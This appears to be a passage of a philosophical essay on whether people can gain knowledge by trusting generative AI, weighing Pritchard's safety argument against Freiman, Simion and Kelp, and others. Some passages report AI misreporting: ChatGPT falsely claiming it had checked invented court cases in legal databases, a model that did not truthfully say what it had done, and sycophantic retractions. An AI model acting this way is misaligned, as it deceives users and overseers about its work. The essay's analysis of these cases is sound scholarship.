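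Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, had already argued that extended cognition does not solve the problem. Philosophers disagree about when a device becomes part of someone's thinking, and even if they agreed, a teacher might be unable to tell whether a particular student met the conditions. Many uses of ChatGPT probably would not meet them, and even when one did, extending one ability might still weaken another ability or a virtue. This last point is the most serious, though Pritchard already concedes much of it in his example of the child who knows countless facts and questions none of them.

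Cassinadri suggests that teachers look instead at what the tool does in each part of a task. A tool can make a task possible, help with it, or do most of what the student could have done. Someone with a satnav might follow its directions without thinking, or combine them with what they remember of the route. Similarly, a student could ask ChatGPT for examples of a concept, then judge which ones are right and explain why. The student doesn't invent the examples but does practice applying the concept. Teachers then have to decide whether this is worthwhile, which depends on the student's age and on which skills matter. Passengers want pilots to be able to fly by hand, for example, but Cassinadri cites two studies in which pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes did so poorly.

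This is more useful to a teacher than asking whether ChatGPT is part of a student's mind. But some of his exercises depend on students finding mistakes, and he was writing about GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the ones students use now. He foresaw this problem and suggested that students could compare perfect answers with imperfect ones.

*From Transcendence to Dependence* (University of Cape Town, 2025) reports an MIT Media Lab finding that people who relied on language models to help write essays gradually became less original and remembered less of their own work. This fits Pritchard's warning about essays, but people would probably remember less of any essay they had not fully written. The finding does not show that their curiosity or tenacity declined, because how much people remember is at best an indirect sign of their intellectual character.

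### How much dependence knowledge can tolerate

People's thinking also depends on circumstances they hardly notice. In *Positive Affect Facilitates Creative Problem Solving* (1987), Alice Isen, Kimberly Daubman and Gary Nowicki gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to attach the candle to the wall so that it would not drip on the floor. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. People who had just watched a few minutes of a comedy film solved the problem much more often than people who had watched a neutral film.

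Situationist philosophers use results like this to argue that trivial features of a situation explain people's thinking better than stable intellectual traits do. This is a problem for robust virtue epistemology. If someone finds the answer because they watched a comedy film, it is unclear why their ability should get most of the credit.

Carter and Pritchard reply in *Epistemic Situationism, Epistemic Dependence, and the Epistemology of Education*. According to Clemente's summary of Pritchard's defense in *Degrees of Epistemic Dependence* (2021), a modest virtue epistemology that allows for epistemic dependence can accept the experimental results. A good mood may help someone solve the candle problem, but they still have to think of using the box. Their ability can contribute significantly to their success without being the main explanation for it.

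Clemente points out that if circumstances can contribute to knowledge, we need to know when they contribute too much, and this reply leaves that open. He proposes that dependence comes in degrees and that the right degree, somewhat like virtue for Aristotle, is a mean between extremes. It should be high enough to fit the experiments and low enough that ability still matters.

The proposal identifies what is missing, but calling the right degree a mean does not locate it. Pritchard's safety condition can help locate it in some cases. If a person's mood could easily have led them to a false belief on the same basis, their belief is unsafe and they lack knowledge, however much ability they showed. If the mood only helped them notice a good solution, it does not threaten their knowledge. But the safety condition does not settle how little a person may contribute when their surroundings reliably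 keep their beliefs true. The case of the schoolchild and her teachers raised the same question.

Appealing to dependence also helps Pritchard's account of education less. Knowledge may need only a modest contribution from the knower, but his educational aim requires lasting traits such as curiosity and tenacity. Pritchard admits that if situationists were right about intellectual virtues, this would be a devastating blow to any education built on them, though he calls their critique highly contentious. The candle experiment does not show that they are right, because a person's performance on one puzzle after one film is weak evidence of whether they are curious or tenacious over the years.

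## Whether AI output is like testimony

On Pritchard's theory, a visitor can learn the way from a helpful resident. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that she could not learn it from a chatbot just by trusting it, even if the chatbot's answer reads much like the resident's. He accepts that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is accurate most of the time, but he thinks knowledge requires more than that.

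### Trusting a person and trusting an object

Pritchard distinguishes object trust from interpersonal trust. A skydiver has object trust in her parachute, meaning she relies on it to open. If it fails, she is disappointed but not betrayed. A wife who trusts her husband to be faithful has interpersonal trust, which he can betray. Interpersonal trust takes more than reliance. For example, someone might rely on a slapdash tax adviser because the adviser's boss audits his work, without trusting the adviser himself.

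An informant who deserves interpersonal trust must at least believe what they say, so a liar who tells the truth by mistake does not deserve it. Pritchard thinks generative AI could never meet this condition, because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the words it produces, and so has no beliefs. He compares it to a thermometer. People who trust a chatbot as they would a person have fallen for the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot that people credited with understanding. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers think current systems do understand language, but says little in reply.

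An example Pritchard borrows from Jennifer Lackey shows that his conclusion about knowledge does not depend on who is right about this. A creationist teaches evolution well because it is part of her job, but she doesn't believe it and tells nobody. Pritchard thinks a pupil who found out would feel betrayed, so the teacher does not deserve interpersonal trust. But he also says that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. What she teaches is accurate, and her job keeps it that way. If her pupils can learn about evolution from her, an informant's lack of belief does not by itself prevent knowledge, so Pritchard needs another reason to deny that people can know things by trusting AI.

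### Why being mostly accurate is not enough

That reason is safety. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if the source could not easily be wrong.
2. A person knows something only if their belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false.
3. Generative AI is usually right, but it could easily be wrong.
4. Therefore, someone whose only basis for a belief is that generative AI produced it does not have knowledge.

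Pritchard supports the first premise with the example of a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He thinks nobody should trust it, despite the good odds. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute for this reason. The second premise is the safety condition from his general theory, and he again illustrates it with the lottery.

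Pritchard supports the third premise by pointing to hallucinations, which are false outputs that a system presents as fact, sometimes with invented sources. He also cites research on image recognition showing that changing a few pixels can make a system misdescribe a picture that looks unchanged to a person. He takes this as evidence that the system does not see what is in the picture and only predicts how people would describe it.

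The conclusion applies only to relying on AI alone. Someone who watches for hallucinations and checks the output against independent evidence can have a safe basis for belief, and so can gain knowledge with AI's help.

### Bullshit, indifference and deceit

Critics often say that chatbots produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter does not care what is true and says whatever will impress or persuade. In *AI and Bullshit*, Pritchard (2026) replies that a bullshitter has motives, such as wanting to look clever, and AI has none. He still finds the comparison apt, because a bullshitter and an AI can both be right most of the time and yet could easily be wrong.

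The two papers differ a little on why AI makes mistakes. In the first, Pritchard adopts Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" to describe what hallucinations reveal. In the second, he has reservations about the phrase because being indifferent to the truth means caring more about other things, and AI does not care about anything.

The second view fits better with his claim that AI has no mind, but it makes AI's errors harder to explain. A working thermometer has no concern for the truth either, yet people learn the temperature from it. So a lack of concern for the truth cannot be what makes a source unsafe. Whether a source is safe depends on how it produces its answers and how easily that process goes wrong.

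The papers also differ in emphasis when discussing future AI. The first leaves open whether later kinds of AI could be trustworthy, though a footnote expresses doubt about agentic AI, which carries out tasks for its users. In the second, Pritchard suspects that many of his points will also apply to future AI.

Pritchard also argues that hallucinations do not look like deceit. When a user points out a false answer, the system usually admits the error, whereas a deceiver would keep defending it. But *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) describes a 2023 incident in which two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the decisions were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

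Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model showed more deception in tests than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.

This weakens Pritchard's argument from ready admissions, though it does not prove that the model intended to deceive anyone. As Pritchard notes, many people who write about AI use "deception" for misleading output that involves no such intention. Admitting an error is also weak evidence of innocence. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, mentions the sycophancy of language models, which is their tendency to go along with the user. A sycophantic model may withdraw true answers as readily as false ones. These cases do support Pritchard's argument about safety, however, because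 if a system can wrongly confirm its own false answers, asking it whether it is sure is not an independent check.

### Testimony without a speaker

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady 2025) reaches a stricter conclusion from a different starting point, the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes giving reasons when challenged. Most philosophers agree that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady infer that machines cannot testify, and that even the output of a machine that never made a mistake would give people no reason to believe anything unless a human being vouched for it.

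Sparrow and Flenady compare AI to Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot does not know that red things are colored or that they are not green, so it has not made a claim. But Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as one could from a light sensor. So someone who has watched the parrot get it right for years has a good reason to believe it. Sparrow and Flenady reply that she is then responsible for the belief. That is fair, but it does not show that she lacks knowledge.

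Their argument is more convincing about ordinary users, who have not tested the machine themselves. These users depend on engineers, companies or regulators to vouch for it, and those people may be unable to check its answers either.

Other philosophers have looked for a new category. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller used the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that resembles testimony, but did not develop the idea. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), Freiman proposes "AI-testimony". To qualify, the output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must generate it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel similar to hearing from a person. A recorded train announcement does not qualify, because a person decided what it would say.

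Freiman then says that a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the output meets these conditions and is true. This is too generous, because a user who believed an AI's lucky guess would count as knowing, and Pritchard's safety condition excludes that kind of luck. Freiman's conditions describe a kind of output better than they explain when people can learn from it.

Bell would keep the concept of testimony as it is and treat AI as if it were a human testifier when that helps answer a particular question, much as scientists use models. Pritchard's argument can be read this way. One can ask how easily a chatbot could be wrong, as one can of a stranger in the street, but the question of sincerity applies only to the stranger.

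### Trustworthiness without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that AI can be trustworthy even if it has no beliefs or good will. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they think machines have obligations because they have functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Others come from a history of success that explains why people keep making things of that kind, and these take priority when the two conflict. Suppose a designer builds a cancer-detecting AI that cannot recognize simple tumors. It works as designed, but it is less trustworthy than one that finds them, because people keep making such systems to find tumors.

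One objection is that people can betray us and machines cannot. Replying to critics in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) use an example from Katherine Hawley. If a colleague always brings extra sandwiches, you can predict that he will tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never owed you any. On this reading, betrayal requires that someone failed to do what they ought to. Kelp and Simion say an AI also ought to do certain things, given its function, so in this thin sense it could betray us. If it could not, and trust required the possibility of betrayal, people would be wrong to say they trust their cars.

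Much of this disagreement with Pritchard is about words, since he agrees that people can trust cars and calls this object trust. The more important difference is over how good a source has to be. Simion and Kelp hold that trustworthiness comes in degrees, applies to particular tasks, and has a threshold that varies with context. A chatbot could therefore be trustworthy for translating menus but not for giving legal advice.

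J. Adam Carter objects that YouTube's recommendation system might perfectly perform its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. Their answer is consistent, but it means that a chatbot's trustworthiness bears on knowledge only if the chatbot's function is to give accurate answers. If people keep using a chatbot mainly because they enjoy talking to it, it could meet its obligations and still be a poor source of information.

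### Which answers could easily be false

Pritchard's third premise is the most doubtful part of his argument. The parachute in his example nearly fails on every jump. But a different parachute could always open at ordinary heights and always fail at extreme ones, where one jump in a hundred takes place. It would also have a 99 percent success rate, but someone jumping from an ordinary height would be in no danger. Likewise, hallucinations show that AI gives some false answers, but not that its true answers were nearly false.

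For some questions, there is evidence that small changes in a conversation made a large difference to ChatGPT's answers. When Magnus asked it about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it answered that it had no information. When he asked about a related, better-known topic first, it produced several paragraphs on the thesis, which were often terrible. One version named the thesis after James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the correct names are in its title. But this was a 2023 version of ChatGPT and an unusually obscure question, so this is weak evidence of how a current model would answer an easy one.

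Pritchard might reply that the safety test covers every belief a basis would produce, as with Mathema's broken calculator. If a user's basis is that the chatbot said so, the chatbot's mistakes about obscure philosophy would count against its answer about the capital of France. But by the same reasoning, Jenny could not learn the way from a passer-by who had absurd views about medicine, and she clearly can. Her basis must therefore be narrower, such as a resident's directions. A chatbot user's basis should be narrowed in the same way, so that the errors that matter are those in answers to questions the user could easily have asked instead.

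Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should normally defer to an AI system that has proved better than they are, but only on the kinds of question for which it has been validated. They should hold back if the system makes recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it, or if they have evidence the system probably did not consider.

Election information is one area where trusting chatbots looks unwise. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that millions of Americans were turning to AI for it, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

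How much this helps Pritchard depends on how common the mistakes are and which questions they affect. If chatbots often get ordinary voting facts wrong, a voter who correctly learns when the polls close could easily have asked about a registration deadline instead and got a wrong answer. Pritchard's conclusion would then be right, but he would hardly need his distinction between safety and reliability, since few people would call such a source reliable. If the mistakes are rare and confined to unusual questions, the voter's belief about when the polls close may be safe.

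### Fallible experts

The argument might seem to imply that nobody can learn from a doctor, since human experts make mistakes too. Pritchard answers that experts who make honest mistakes are at least trying to be accurate. That difference is real, but it concerns why the error happens, not how easily it could have happened. A sincere doctor who often misdiagnoses a rare disease is still an unsafe source about that disease.

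Pritchard's treatment of the lottery and the newspaper offers a better answer. When a competent doctor gets a routine diagnosis wrong, something has usually gone wrong first, such as a mix-up of test results, and hospitals have procedures to catch it. A chatbot can produce a false answer while working normally. Less would therefore have to change for the chatbot to be wrong than for the doctor, even if the two are wrong equally often.

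This answer doesn't imply that people can always gain knowledge by trusting experts, or that they can never gain it by trusting AI. Forecasting an election a year ahead is hard even when nothing goes wrong, so people may not be able to know the result by trusting a forecaster. But Kelp and Simion point out that AI is much better than human doctors at diagnosing certain cancers. If its errors in those cases are rare and remote, Pritchard has no reason to treat it as less safe than a doctor.

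### Independent checks and safe AI

Mathematics offers the clearest example of AI output with independent support. Suppose a chatbot writes a proof in a formal language that lets a separate program check every step, and the proof passes.

A mathematician who then accepts the proof is not just trusting the chatbot, because the checker would very probably have rejected a faulty argument, however easily the chatbot could have produced one. She still depends on technology, especially if the proof is too long for anyone to read, but she relies on a program built to test proofs. Her position is close to that of Hardwig's physicists, who could not personally verify everything in their own paper.

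Magnus asks why anyone would consult a chatbot if they have to check its answer elsewhere. In the proof example, the chatbot is still useful because finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. His question has more force for the voter, who could just look up the polling hours on an official website.

Neither of Pritchard's 2026 papers uses the phrase "epistemic dependence", but his general theory also seems to imply that if an AI system's answers to some kind of question could not easily be false, someone could gain knowledge by trusting it, much as Jenny does by trusting an honest stranger. The system would not need beliefs, and the user would not need to check each answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take a similar view, though they require only that the system track the truth reliably. Pritchard says that if developers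 fixed the problems that make generative AI unsafe, it would at least deserve object trust.

The user would still have to contribute some ability of her own, and this is harder with a chatbot. Jenny would have walked away from a stranger who seemed shifty or confused. Magnus considers five ways in which people judge a source, and finds that chatbots frustrate all of them to some extent:

- **Authority:** A chatbot has no standing as an expert, because it has no concern for the truth.
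- **Style:** People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can write like one whether or not its answer is right.
- **Plausibility:** Users can reject absurd answers, but a plausible one might be a guess.
- **Calibration:** Getting the familiar parts of a topic right is little sign that it will get the rest right.
- **Sampling:** Asking several chatbots adds little, and asking better sources makes the chatbot unnecessary.

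A chatbot user who can only reject absurd answers contributes very little, but so does the six-year-old whose school chooses reliable teachers for her. If Pritchard counts the child's contribution as significant, he should probably say the same of the user's when the chatbot's developers have made its answers just as safe.
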